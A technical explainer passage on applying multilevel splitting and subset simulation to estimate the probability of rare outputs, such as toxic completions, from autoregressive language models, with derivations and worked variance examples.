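# Multilevel splitting and subset simulation for rare outputs of autoregressive language models

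## What do multilevel splitting and subset simulation do, and what is estimated in a language model?

Multilevel splitting and subset simulation are Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by repeated random simulation. Both are used for events so rare that ordinary simulation would almost never produce them. They define a series of easier events leading to the rare one, estimate the chance of getting from each to the next, and multiply those chances. Splitting dates from the early 1950s, when it was used to simulate particles passing through matter. Structural engineers introduced subset simulation in 2001 for problems such as how a building responds to an earthquake. In 2026, researchers applied versions of both to language models, whose worst outputs may be very rare in any one conversation but still occur daily across a large user base.

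### The probability in question

A language model handles text as tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Models that write this way are autoregressive. Call the prompt together with the tokens generated so far the prefix, written $x_{1:t}$, where $t$ counts the generated tokens, and call the finished sequence $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ the completion. The probability of a completion is then a product with one factor per token:

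$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}).$$

Anyone who has the model can sample completions and compute the exact probability of any given one, but they cannot add up the probabilities of a whole class of completions because there are too many. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies small models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows more than $10^{93}$ different completions of 20 tokens.

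The estimation problem fixes a model and a prompt and asks how often the completion has some property. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, define the property through a score $R(x)$, usually the output of a separate classifier, and a threshold $\gamma$. The target is

$$p = P\big(R(X) \ge \gamma\big),$$

with $X$ a random completion from the model. One of their prompts opens a children's story about a girl who finds a huge old cabinet in the living room. The model is TinyStories-33M, a small story-writing model, the score comes from a toxicity classifier, and $p$ is about $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. This number depends on the classifier as much as on the model. Swap in a more lenient classifier and the same model has a different $p$.

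A probability of $10^{-6}$ looks negligible until one multiplies it by traffic. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, and one in a million of those is 2,500 messages, every day. (Real traffic is not one prompt sent over and over, so a value of $p$ for a single prompt does not convert directly into a daily count.)

Wu and Hilton studied a related task that is easy to confuse with this one. They draw the prompt at random from a specified distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and let the model answer deterministically, always with its single most probable next token. The quantity of interest is the probability that this answer is a particular token $t$:

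$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[M(x) = t\big].$$

Their prompts are strings of independently drawn tokens, such as hexadecimal characters, or "He screamed:" followed by random capitals. The target tokens have probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same task. In this task $p$ is a share of prompts, whereas with a fixed prompt it is a share of the completions to that prompt. All the randomness then comes from the model's draws, one token at a time.

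The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research group behind the random-prompt version, acknowledges an obvious weakness of that version in a companion post, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. ARC writes that a filter could block a single dangerous token, and that the behaviours that worry people probably involve long stretches of generation. ARC also allows for $\mathcal{D}$ to be the output of another generative model. The two tasks are then nearly the same, because the random prompt is itself a completion and the rare event is that a second model responds to it with $t$. A method for one task can therefore be informative about the other, but a result on random strings of capitals does not show that a method works on a chatbot's replies.

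### Why plain sampling fails

The obvious estimator is direct Monte Carlo: draw $N$ completions independently and report the fraction that show the event. The number of hits follows a binomial distribution, so the fraction has variance $p(1-p)/N$. Its standard deviation divided by $p$, the relative standard deviation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

For small $p$, this is close to one over the square root of the expected number of hits. An error of 10% therefore requires 100 expected hits, or about $10^8$ completions at $p = 10^{-6}$. At 200 tokens per completion, that is 20 billion generated tokens for a single prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest about $10^6$ samples for an event of probability $10^{-5}$, which gives ten expected hits and an error of about 32%.

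When fewer than one hit is expected, the estimator mostly returns zero. Wu and Hilton point out that a zero cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. They limited each estimation method to $2^{16}$ model calls, about 65,000, so that direct sampling would almost never produce a hit. To get reference values, they ran $2^{32}$ samples. This yields only about four expected hits for a token with probability $10^{-9}$, so the reference values for tokens this rare are uncertain by roughly half their value.

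One alternative is importance sampling, which draws samples from a distribution $Q$ under which the event is common, instead of from the original distribution $P$, and corrects for the change by giving each sample the weight $P(x)/Q(x)$. The weighted average still has the right expected value, as long as $Q$ can produce everything that counts as the event. Its accuracy depends on the choice of $Q$. Cérou and Guyader (2014) warn in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that a standard recipe for choosing $Q$ can perform badly, even compared with plain Monte Carlo, when the event has two or more most likely ways of happening. This may be a problem for text, since a story can turn toxic in many ways.

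Splitting redirects sampling effort without changing the underlying distribution. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, calls importance sampling intrusive because it modifies the process under study.

### The product formula

Choose increasing levels $\gamma_1 < \gamma_2 < \dots < \gamma_m = \gamma$ on the score. A completion that reaches a level has also reached all the lower ones, so the events are nested, and by the definition of conditional probability

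$$p = P(R \ge \gamma_1)\,\prod_{k=2}^{m} P\big(R \ge \gamma_k \mid R \ge \gamma_{k-1}\big).$$

This identity is exact. It is useful because a probability of $10^{-6}$ is the product of six factors of 0.1, and a factor of 0.1 is easy to estimate.

In that case, subset simulation with 1,000 particles, which are the samples that the algorithm keeps, copies or discards, begins with 1,000 ordinary draws. It sets the first level at the 100th-highest score and keeps the best 100 samples as seeds. It then generates 900 new samples that also lie above the level, which brings the population back to 1,000. The best 100 of this new population define the second level, and so on. Six levels require $1{,}000 + 5 \times 900 = 5{,}500$ evaluations.

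If the 1,000 samples at each level were independent, each estimated factor would have a relative variance of $(1 - 0.1)/(1{,}000 \times 0.1) = 0.009$. Relative variances of independent factors very nearly add, so the product has a relative variance of about $6 \times 0.009 = 0.054$ and a relative standard deviation of about 23%. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 18.5 million completions to match that error, and with 5,500 completions its estimate would be zero in more than 99 runs out of 100.

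Splitting's advantage over direct sampling grows as the event gets rarer. For a given accuracy, the number of completions direct sampling needs grows as $1/p$, while the number of levels in splitting grows only as the logarithm of $1/p$. Going from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ doubles the number of levels from six to twelve and raises the idealised error from 23% to about a third. Direct sampling would need a million times as many completions. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) applies the same calculation to a probability of $10^{-20}$, with twenty levels and 1,000 particles, and gets a variance of about $1.8 \times 10^{-41}$, against $10^{-23}$ for direct sampling. The paper rightly calls this setting oversimplified. The particles at one level descend from a few survivors of the level before, and this correlation raises the true error above the idealised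 one.

In *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, Liu, Wang and Wang (2025) used subset simulation to estimate how often a small power grid loses stability after a fault, an event with a probability near $5 \times 10^{-4}$. They used the same settings, a probability of 0.1 per level and 1,000 samples, which required four levels and about 3,700 evaluations. Over 100 repeated runs, the estimates varied by 33%. Direct Monte Carlo with the same amount of computation varied by 69% and returned zero in 22 of its 100 runs. But the formula for independent samples would have predicted a variation of about 17% for subset simulation, half of what they observed.

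For a given number of levels, the variance is smallest when the levels are spaced so that all the conditional probabilities are equal. If a single step of probability 0.001 replaced three of the six levels above, about one of the 1,000 particles would cross it, and the idealised error would rise from 23% to around 100%. Under simplified assumptions, L'Ecuyer and colleagues derive an optimal probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, for each step, which means about seven levels for $p = 10^{-6}$, and the customary 0.1 is close enough to this optimum.

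Nobody knows in advance which scores correspond to steps of 0.1, so practitioners usually set each level by ranking the current particles, as in the worked case. Cérou and Guyader prove that for large populations this adaptive method is as precise as using the best-placed fixed levels.

### Branching paths and refreshed inputs

The product formula does not specify how to obtain more samples above a level once a few exist. Two methods for doing this come from different fields.

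One is to copy the process while it runs. Kahn and Harris described this in 1951 for particles in transit. When a particle enters a more important region, the simulation replaces it with two, gives each half the weight, and treats them independently from then on. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) explains the method with a queue that starts empty. The goal is to estimate the probability that the queue grows to some great length before it empties again. Each time a simulated path reaches a new threshold, the algorithm splits it into several subpaths, which share the same history but continue separately. A path stops when it reaches the target length or the queue empties. The estimate is the number of subpaths that reach the target divided by the number that would have reached it if every subpath had succeeded.

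Glasserman and colleagues show that each split should make enough copies for one, on average, to reach the next threshold, which means about ten copies when the chance of reaching it is 0.1. The population would double at every level with twenty copies and halve with five. The usual way to prevent this is to keep the total number of particles constant and divide the copies among the paths that reached the threshold, which L'Ecuyer and colleagues consider more robust. Cérou and Guyader's adaptive multilevel splitting (2007) also sets the levels during the run. *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2015) describes each step as removing the $k$ worst of $n$ particles and replacing them with $k$ better ones.

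Subset simulation, which comes from engineering, does not need a process that unfolds in time. In *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, Au and Beck (2001) treat the system as a function from a random input to an output, and failure as a region of the input space. One of their examples is a five-storey building under uncertain ground motion. A particle is a complete input, and the algorithm makes new particles by altering old ones. The algorithm only requires the ability to run the system, and *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) gives this as a reason to use it in finance and biology.

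The changes to the particles must follow rules that give the new particles the right distribution. Subset simulation uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way to sample from a distribution that one cannot draw from directly. It starts at one point, proposes a random change, accepts or rejects it, and repeats from the resulting point. The next point depends only on the current one, so the sequence is a Markov chain. With a suitable acceptance rule, the points follow the target distribution in the long run. The classic choice, the Metropolis rule, uses only the ratio of the proposed point's probability to the current point's. In subset simulation, the distribution above a level is the original distribution cut off at that level and divided by the probability of reaching it. That probability is unknown, but it cancels in the ratio, so the algorithm can apply the Metropolis rule and also reject any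 proposal whose score falls below the level.

The literature does not use the names "multilevel splitting" and "subset simulation" consistently. Cérou and Guyader treat them as synonyms, and *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces subset simulation, the engineers' method, to the older splitting technique. Parulekar and Liu use the name "adaptive multilevel splitting" for an algorithm that refreshes complete points with a Markov chain, which this report classes as subset simulation. The important practical distinction is whether a particle is an unfinished path or a finished object.

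In a language model, an unfinished path is a prefix. The algorithm starts many generations from the same prompt and stops them all at a checkpoint, say after 20 tokens. It copies the prefixes that look most likely to end in the rare event, drops some of the others, and lets the model continue each copy with fresh random draws. Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble method works this way and gives each prefix a weight, which corrects the final estimate for the algorithm favouring some prefixes over others. Every token still comes from the original model. The algorithm needs a score for each unfinished text, which is difficult because a story that will turn toxic in its last sentence may look harmless at token 20.

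When the objects are finished completions, the algorithm edits those that have reached the current level, for instance by replacing a token or by cutting the text at some position and having the model write a new ending. It keeps an edit only if the acceptance rule allows it and the score stays above the level. Complete text is easier to score than partial text, but it is hard to edit in small steps. An engineer can change a wind speed or a ground acceleration slightly and expect a slightly different outcome. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, and changing a single word can give the rest of the sentence a probability near zero under the model.

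## Can a token prefix serve as the state of a Markov process?

Multilevel splitting copies a partial output and has the model continue each copy separately. This works only if the copy contains everything that affects what comes next. Such a copy is a Markov state, meaning that given the state, the future does not depend on how the process reached it. The whole prefix is a Markov state because the model computes its next-token probabilities from the prefix alone. The last token is not enough, since what follows "the" depends on the words before it.

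*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that a token sequence can serve as the state of a Markov chain for any autoregressive model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window (the maximum number of tokens the model can read at once). Until the window is full, the chain can move only to sequences that add one token to the current one, so nearly all its transition probabilities are zero.

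Enlarging the state to make it Markov is common in splitting. *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities* (Bréhier and Lelièvre, 2018) estimates the probability that a diffusion, a continuous motion driven by random noise, is above a threshold at a fixed time. This probability depends on the current position and the time remaining, so the state includes both. When the event concerns an average over the path, the state also includes the running average. A prefix needs no such additions, because its length gives the time and its text contains the whole history.

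### Restarting from a saved prefix

To restart generation, a program needs only the text of the prefix and fresh random numbers. If two copies share the state of the random number generator, they produce the same ending. In practice, the program also keeps the model's cached computation. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, stores intermediate vectors for every token it has read and reuses them for each later token. These vectors are computed from the text, so they add nothing to the state. They only save rereading the prefix, and several copies can share one cache for the tokens they have in common.

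Copying a prefix saves more tokens when the copying happens later. Producing ten separate completions of 200 tokens requires generating 2,000 tokens. Branching all ten from one prefix at token 20 requires 1,820, and branching at token 180 requires only 380, but the completions then share nine tenths of their text.

### A chain that never returns

The possible prefixes form a tree. Its root is the prompt, every node has one child for each token in the vocabulary, and each generated token moves the process one step away from the root. Exactly one path leads to any node, so the process never visits a state twice. (Zekri and colleagues' chain can repeat states once the window is full, because their state is the window's contents and the oldest token drops out. The complete text still never repeats.)

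Generation ends when the model draws a special stop token or reaches a length limit. Without a limit, a model could write forever with positive probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probabilities of its finite texts would then sum to less than one. A limit removes this problem, but some completions may then break off mid-sentence, and the definition of the rare event has to cover them. Below, $T$ is the length limit, and a completion that stops earlier stays unchanged until $T$.

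A diffusion, by contrast, can rise above a level, fall back and rise again, and it can come arbitrarily close to a place it has been before. Bréhier and Lelièvre apply adaptive multilevel splitting to such paths and score each one by the highest value it reached. They replace a low-scoring path with a copy of a higher-scoring one, which branches off at the moment the original first exceeded the replaced path's score. However, a path may cross the final threshold and be below it again at the end. For Brownian motion that starts below the threshold, half the paths that cross it end above it, but the share can be tiny for a process with a strong pull back towards its centre. Bréhier and Lelièvre note that every path in the run may then have crossed the threshold with none above it at the end, so the estimate is zero.

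Text has a version of this problem because a prefix's score can fall as the model adds tokens, even though the model never removes any. A character in a story may threaten another and then apologise, and a toxicity classifier may rate the finished story as harmless. Only some events avoid this problem, such as a certain word appearing anywhere in the text, which stays true once the model writes the word.

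The tree also has a disadvantage, which is that its structure does not guarantee that similar prefixes have similar futures. Two prefixes that differ by a comma are separate nodes with no common descendants, though their futures are probably similar. In a diffusion in a few dimensions, by contrast, two paths that reach nearly the same point at the same time have nearly the same future, whatever their histories, so what one learns from the first applies to the second.

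### The prefix value function

The quantity that matters most about a prefix is the probability that its completion will show the rare event $A$. Liu and colleagues call this the prefix value function:

$$\psi_t(x_{1:t}) = P\big(A \mid X_{1:t} = x_{1:t}\big).$$

Physicists call the same quantity the committor. Before the first token, it equals the probability to be estimated, $\psi_0 = p$. The committor then changes randomly as tokens are generated, ending at $\psi_T = 1$ if the event occurred and $\psi_T = 0$ if it did not.

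The path has no drift. By the law of total probability, the chance of the event from a prefix is the average of the chances after each possible next token $v$:

$$\psi_t(x_{1:t}) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid x_{1:t})\,\psi_{t+1}(x_{1:t}, v) = \mathbb{E}\big[\psi_{t+1}(X_{1:t+1}) \mid X_{1:t} = x_{1:t}\big].$$

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. By the optional stopping theorem, this equality also holds at random stopping points, such as the first token at which $\psi$ reaches some value $c$, under a condition such as a bounded stopping time. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (2026) notes that the length limit bounds the stopping time.

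If each completion stops at the first token where $\psi$ reaches $c$, or at its end if $\psi$ never does, the average of $\psi$ over the stopping points is still $p$. Since $\psi$ is at least $c$ at the stopping point of every completion that reaches $c$, the probability of reaching $c$ is at most $p/c$. For $p = 10^{-6}$ and $c = 1/2$, at most two completions in a million reach a point where the event is as likely as not, and at least half of those go on to show the event. A score equal to $\psi$ would therefore avoid the trouble that Bréhier and Lelièvre describe, but an arbitrary score might not.

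### Where the outcome is decided

The martingale property also shows how the uncertainty about the outcome divides among the tokens. Write the total change as a sum of steps, $\psi_T - \psi_0 = \sum_t D_t$ with $D_t = \psi_t - \psi_{t-1}$. Given everything up to token $t-1$, the step $D_t$ has mean zero, so for any earlier step $D_s$

$$\mathbb{E}[D_s D_t] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_s\,\mathbb{E}[D_t \mid X_{1:t-1}]\big] = 0.$$

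The steps are uncorrelated and their variances add. Since $\psi_T$ is either 0 or 1 and has mean $p$, its variance is $p(1-p)$, and

$$p(1-p) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Var}\big(\psi_t(X_{1:t}) \mid X_{1:t-1}\big)\Big].$$

Liu and colleagues derive a more general variance formula for their Weighted Ensemble estimate. It reduces to this one for a single particle with a checkpoint at every token. The left side is the variance of one direct Monte Carlo sample. A position contributes to the right side only if the choice of token there changes the probability of the event. If $\psi$ barely changes for 150 tokens and then jumps, the token that causes the jump determines whether the event occurs.

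For rare events, the last few tokens can dominate the sum even when every token on the successful path raises $\psi$ by the same factor. Suppose that the event requires six tokens in a row to fall in some permitted set, that each does so with probability 0.1, and that one miss rules the event out. Then $p = 10^{-6}$, and $\psi$ rises tenfold at every token on the successful path. The sixth token accounts for 90% of the variance and the fifth for 9%, while the first contributes less than one part in 100,000. This is because the sum squares the absolute changes in $\psi$, which are tiny at the early steps.

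Ratios treat the six tokens equally. Along any completion that shows the event, the ratios $\psi_t/\psi_{t-1}$ multiply to exactly $1/p$. Each of them also has a direct meaning. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a paper on forcing a model's output to follow a grammar, gives the rule for the next token when the event is certain to happen:

$$P(v \mid x_{1:t}, A) = P(v \mid x_{1:t})\,\frac{\psi_{t+1}(x_{1:t}, v)}{\psi_t(x_{1:t})}.$$

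The ratio is the factor by which conditioning on the event raises or lowers the probability of a token. Splitting needs the factor $1/p$ to build up over several stages. Suppose the event is that the last token is a certain symbol, which has probability $10^{-6}$ whatever came before. Then $\psi$ stays at $10^{-6}$ until the final draw, so no prefix is better than any other and copying prefixes does not help.

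Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, measured $\psi$ token by token for a correct answer to a mathematics problem, an event that is not usually rare. They took one solution per problem from each of seven models, had the model finish it 64 times from every token position, and counted the correct answers. In one solution, $\psi$ fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at a single token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. It recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. These changes are compatible with a martingale, which only has to stay level on average. By the bound above, at most one in five continuations from 0.16 would ever reach 0.80.

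Ko and colleagues call a token a cliff if the estimated chance of success drops there by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise. They then restarted wrong solutions on either side of the first cliff, using new continuations that had not been used to find it. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school-level problems, 60% of single attempts succeeded from just before the cliff and 23% from just after it, so a single token can make a large difference.

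The martingale property casts doubt on some of the cliffs, though. Drawing a token of probability $q$ can lower $\psi$ by at most $1-q$, because the alternatives have total probability $1-q$. For Qwen3-8B, Ko and colleagues class 48% of the cliffs as deterministic, meaning the model gave the token a probability above 0.99. The true drop at such a token is at most 0.01, yet their rule requires an estimated drop of at least 0.18. Most of these cliffs are probably noise. With $\psi$ steady at 0.5 and 64 continuations per position, the rule would fire by chance roughly once in 360 tokens. Using different settings for the original solution than for the continuations could also produce them.

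*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found that, among tokens that are not near-certain, a token's probability has minimal correlation with the likelihood that the outcome changes there. The slight correlation was positive, so unlikely tokens were not the main turning points.

Finding the turning points by brute force takes a lot of compute; Ko and colleagues used 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 solutions. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search that needs less compute. It estimates $\psi$ at both ends of a segment and subdivides the segment only if the two values differ enough. This can miss a fall followed by a recovery. In the solution above, $\psi$ differs by only 0.11 between the ends of one segment (0.69 and 0.80), although it fell to 0.16 in between. Neither approach is practical for a rare event, because 64 continuations from a prefix with $\psi = 10^{-4}$ will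 almost always give an estimate of zero. Splitting algorithms therefore need a substitute for $\psi$.

### Summing over the next token

Unlike most simulators, a language model gives the exact probability of every next token in a single run on a prefix, so a program can sum over one step instead of sampling it. In the six-token example, the program could generate five tokens and then record the total probability of the permitted tokens at the sixth position. The average is still $p$, but the last term of the variance sum disappears, so direct Monte Carlo would need only a tenth as many samples for the same accuracy.

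The sum requires $\psi$ after each possible token as well as the token's probability. That is easy if the event depends on which token comes last. If a separate classifier has to judge the finished text, the exact sum needs one classifier call for every token in the vocabulary, or 48,262 calls for the small models in Wu and Hilton's study. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, face this problem at the final token, where they need an approximation to the classifier. At earlier positions, they sum over the whole vocabulary using a learned approximation to $\psi$ that gives values for all next tokens at once.

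### When the description changes or fails

The probability $p$ depends on both the model and its sampling settings. Sampling at temperature $\theta$ raises every next-token probability to the power $1/\theta$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If a token has probability 0.001 and its only alternative has probability 0.999, the token's probability falls to about one in a million at $\theta = 0.5$ and rises to about 3% at $\theta = 2$. An estimate made at one temperature can therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude for a service that runs at another.

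Truncated sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, can make a rare event impossible. A grammar filter that removes invalid tokens does not reproduce the model's distribution over valid texts, because the remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities, whereas true conditioning would multiply each token's probability by the ratio given above. The prefix is still a Markov state under all these settings if the rule for choosing a token uses only the prefix. But $\psi$ and $p$ depend on the settings, so the estimate must use those of the system in question.

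The Markov description fails when something outside the text influences what comes next. An AI agent may edit files, query a database or wait for a user's reply. Two identical transcripts can then have different futures because the files differ or one user is less patient. Hidden reasoning causes the same problem if a provider returns only the final answer, since the missing tokens are part of the state.

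The function $\psi$ remains a martingale even here, as long as it means the probability of the event given the visible text so far, but restarting from that text alone fails. Dependence on the past is not the obstacle, since Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Weighted Ensemble estimates are unbiased without Markov dynamics. But each copy still needs its own continuation with the right distribution, so the program must copy the hidden state, even if the algorithm never uses it. It can do this for an agent in a virtual machine by saving the whole machine, and for a user played by a second language model by saving that model's full prompt and text, but it cannot copy a real customer. Copies of an agent also can't share a live database that they all write to, because each would change the conditions for the others.

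## How does splitting run on prefixes, and when does it reduce the error?

The simplest version to run on a language model keeps the number of particles constant by drawing each new population from the survivors, a variant that *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) calls fixed-effort splitting. With $N$ particles and checkpoints at token positions $t_1 < \dots < t_m = T$, it works as follows:

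1. Generate $N$ prefixes from the prompt, up to the first checkpoint.
2. Score each prefix, keep those above the level for this checkpoint, and record the surviving fraction $\hat q_k$.
3. Draw $N$ prefixes from the survivors at random, with replacement.
4. Let the model continue each of them to the next checkpoint with fresh random draws.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last checkpoint, where the test is the rare event itself.

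The estimate is the product of the surviving fractions, $\hat p = \hat q_1 \hat q_2 \cdots \hat q_m$. If no prefix survives one of the checkpoints, the estimate is zero. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) gives a small example in which five simulated paths start from each of three levels. Two, three and two of them reach the next level, so the estimate is $\frac25 \cdot \frac35 \cdot \frac25 = 0.096$. The method also requires every simulated path to end, and the length limit ensures this for text.

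A prefix that scores below a level must have no chance of leading to the event. Otherwise, the program estimates the probability that a completion shows the event and also passes every level, which is less than $p$. For example, it could miss a story that is harmless at token 20 and toxic at token 200. If this condition may fail, the program has to keep some low-scoring prefixes and weight them, as Liu and colleagues do in their Weighted Ensemble method.

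### Why the estimate is unbiased

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many runs equals the true value. It is not obvious that the product of surviving fractions is unbiased, because the fractions depend on each other. The program measures the second fraction on continuations of whichever prefixes survived the first checkpoint.

The proof follows the prefix value function $\psi$, the probability that a prefix ends in the event. Let $\bar\psi_k$ be the average of $\psi$ over the $N$ prefixes that arrive at checkpoint $k$, before the program drops any, and define

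$$M_k = \hat q_1 \cdots \hat q_{k-1}\,\bar\psi_k.$$

Between one checkpoint and the next, the program changes the population in three ways:

- It drops the prefixes below the level. These have $\psi = 0$, so the total of $\psi$ stays the same and the average over the survivors rises to $\bar\psi_k/\hat q_k$. The factor $\hat q_k$ that enters the product cancels this rise exactly.
- It draws $N$ copies. Every survivor has the same expected number of copies, so the expected average of $\psi$ does not change.
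- It continues the copies. Since $\psi$ is a martingale, the expected average again does not change.

The expected value of $M_{k+1}$, given everything up to checkpoint $k$, is therefore $M_k$. The first prefixes are sampled directly from the model, so $M_1$ has mean $p$. At the last checkpoint, $\psi$ is 1 for completions that show the event and 0 for the others, so $\bar\psi_m = \hat q_m$ and $M_m = \hat p$. So $\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = p$ for any number of particles.

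The drawing step only requires every survivor to have the same expected number of copies. The program can therefore divide the copies almost evenly, which removes some of the noise. With $N = 1{,}000$ and 60 survivors, for instance, each survivor gets 16 or 17 copies. The same condition allows Glasserman and colleagues to randomise the number of copies when the ideal number is not whole. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2018) proves by induction that the estimate is unbiased when each survivor gets a fixed number of copies.

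Direct Monte Carlo is unbiased too, so the case for splitting has to rest on its variance.

### Twenty tokens in a row

Suppose a model writes 20 tokens, each of which is "b" with probability 1/2 regardless of the others, and the event is that all 20 are "b". Then $p = 2^{-20}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$. (Nobody would need sampling here. The event contains a single completion, and the model gives its probability exactly. The known answer makes the example useful as a test.)

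Place a checkpoint after every fourth token and keep the prefixes that contain only "b". Each prefix passes with probability 1/16, so about 62 of 1,000 survive. The relative variance of each surviving fraction is $(1 - \frac{1}{16})/(1{,}000 \cdot \frac{1}{16}) = 0.015$. All survivors at a checkpoint are the same string, so it makes no difference which of them the program copies, and the five fractions vary independently. The relative variance of the product is

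$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = 1.015^5 - 1 \approx 0.077,$$

which is a relative standard deviation of about 28%. The run generates 20,000 tokens, as many as 1,000 ordinary completions. Direct Monte Carlo with 1,000 completions has a relative standard deviation of about 3,200% and returns zero in 999 runs out of 1,000. It would need about 13.6 million completions to match splitting.

This comparison slightly favors splitting, because both methods could stop generating a text at the first token that is not "b", and direct sampling would gain more from doing so. For the same 20,000 tokens, direct sampling would get about ten times as many completions, and splitting would get about twice as many particles. The error would then be about 1,000% for direct sampling and 19% for splitting.

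The spacing of the checkpoints matters a great deal. All the rows below use 1,000 particles and 20,000 tokens.

| Tokens between checkpoints | Chance of passing each checkpoint | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 14% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 17% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 28% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 36% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 176% |
| 20 (direct Monte Carlo) | 1/1,048,576 | about 3,200% |

In this example, extra checkpoints require no extra computation and always reduce the error. With real text, they may not do either, because each score may need a classifier call and prefixes that survive the same checkpoint can have very different chances of leading to the rare output.

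Lagnoux and Lezaud's variance formula shows how much such differences increase the error. It applies when every survivor gets a fixed number of copies, here 16. If all survivors have the same $\psi$, the error is 27%, almost the same as with fixed effort. When survivors differ, each checkpoint adds a term proportional to the squared relative spread of $\psi$ among them. Suppose that one in sixteen survivors of some checkpoint is certain to pass the next one and the rest are certain to fail, but the score does not show which is which. The error then rises to 55%, exactly what it would be without the second of these checkpoints, because each survivor's text already determines whether it will pass.

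### When one token decides everything

In the earlier example, the last token is a certain symbol with probability $10^{-6}$ after any prefix. Copying some prefixes rather than others therefore doesn't make the event more likely. The 1,000 particles amount to 1,000 independent draws at token 20, and the relative standard deviation is about 3,200%, the same as for direct Monte Carlo.

Splitting does not reduce the error when the first token determines whether the event occurs. If one possible first token has probability $10^{-6}$ and makes the event certain, and every other token rules it out, then in about 999 of every 1,000 runs with 1,000 particles, no particle draws that token and the estimate is zero. In the remaining run, one particle draws it and the estimate is 1/1,000, which is a thousand times too high. Copying that particle does not correct the estimate, because the token was drawn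 before the first checkpoint.

For splitting to work, the outcome has to be decided in several moderate steps, with a checkpoint after each. When survivors have equal prospects, the relative variance is roughly

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1-q_k}{q_k},$$

where $q_k$ is the chance of passing checkpoint $k$. The smallest $q_k$ dominates this sum. One step of probability $10^{-4}$ needs a million particles to bring its own contribution down to a 10% error, however easy the other steps are. A toxic story that builds up over several sentences therefore suits splitting much better than one that turns on a single improbable word.

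### Using the next-token probabilities

Summing over all possible next tokens, instead of sampling one, helps in some of the cases where a single token decides the outcome. In the example above, where that token is the last one, a single prefix gives exactly $10^{-6}$. If the probability varies between prefixes, only that variation contributes to the error. For example, if the symbol has probability $10^{-5}$ after a tenth of all prefixes and cannot occur after the rest, the relative standard deviation with 1,000 prefixes is about 9.5%.

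If the first token determines whether the rare output occurs, and that token is known, one run of the model on the prompt gives its probability. The program then starts every particle from that token and multiplies the result by $10^{-6}$. If the token is unknown, the program can generate one completion from each possible first token and weight it by the token's probability. With the 48,262-token vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's small models, this takes 48,262 completions and is exact in the example. Direct sampling with the same number of completions has an error of about 455%. Covering all pairs of first and second tokens would take over two billion completions, so this approach is practical for only one position.

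The trick also works when the decisive token can come anywhere. Let the event be that a certain token $v^*$ appears somewhere in the text. Then

$$p = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{v^* \text{ is not in } X_{1:t-1}\}\; P(v^* \mid X_{1:t-1})\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each term is the chance that $v^*$ makes its first appearance at position $t$. The program generates ordinary completions and adds up the probability of $v^*$ at each position until it appears. This needs no extra model runs, since generating a token already involves computing these probabilities. If $v^*$ has probability $5 \times 10^{-8}$ at each of 20 positions, nearly every completion gives a sum of $10^{-6}$, while counting appearances would almost always give zero.

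The sum is much less useful if $v^*$ is likely only after a rare phrase. If the phrase occurs in one completion in 500,000 and $v^*$ then follows half the time, $p$ is again $10^{-6}$, but a sample of 1,000 completions will almost never contain the phrase. The program must still use splitting to reach the phrase, and can then sum over the next token.

### Levels set during the run

Adaptive multilevel splitting sets its levels during the run and lets a copy branch off at any token instead of only at a checkpoint. The particles are finished completions. Call the highest score that any prefix of a completion reaches, including the full text, the height of that completion. The algorithm then runs as follows:

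1. Generate $N$ completions and compute their heights.
2. Take the $k$-th lowest height as the level $z$, and discard every completion whose height is at or below $z$. Let $K$ be the number discarded.
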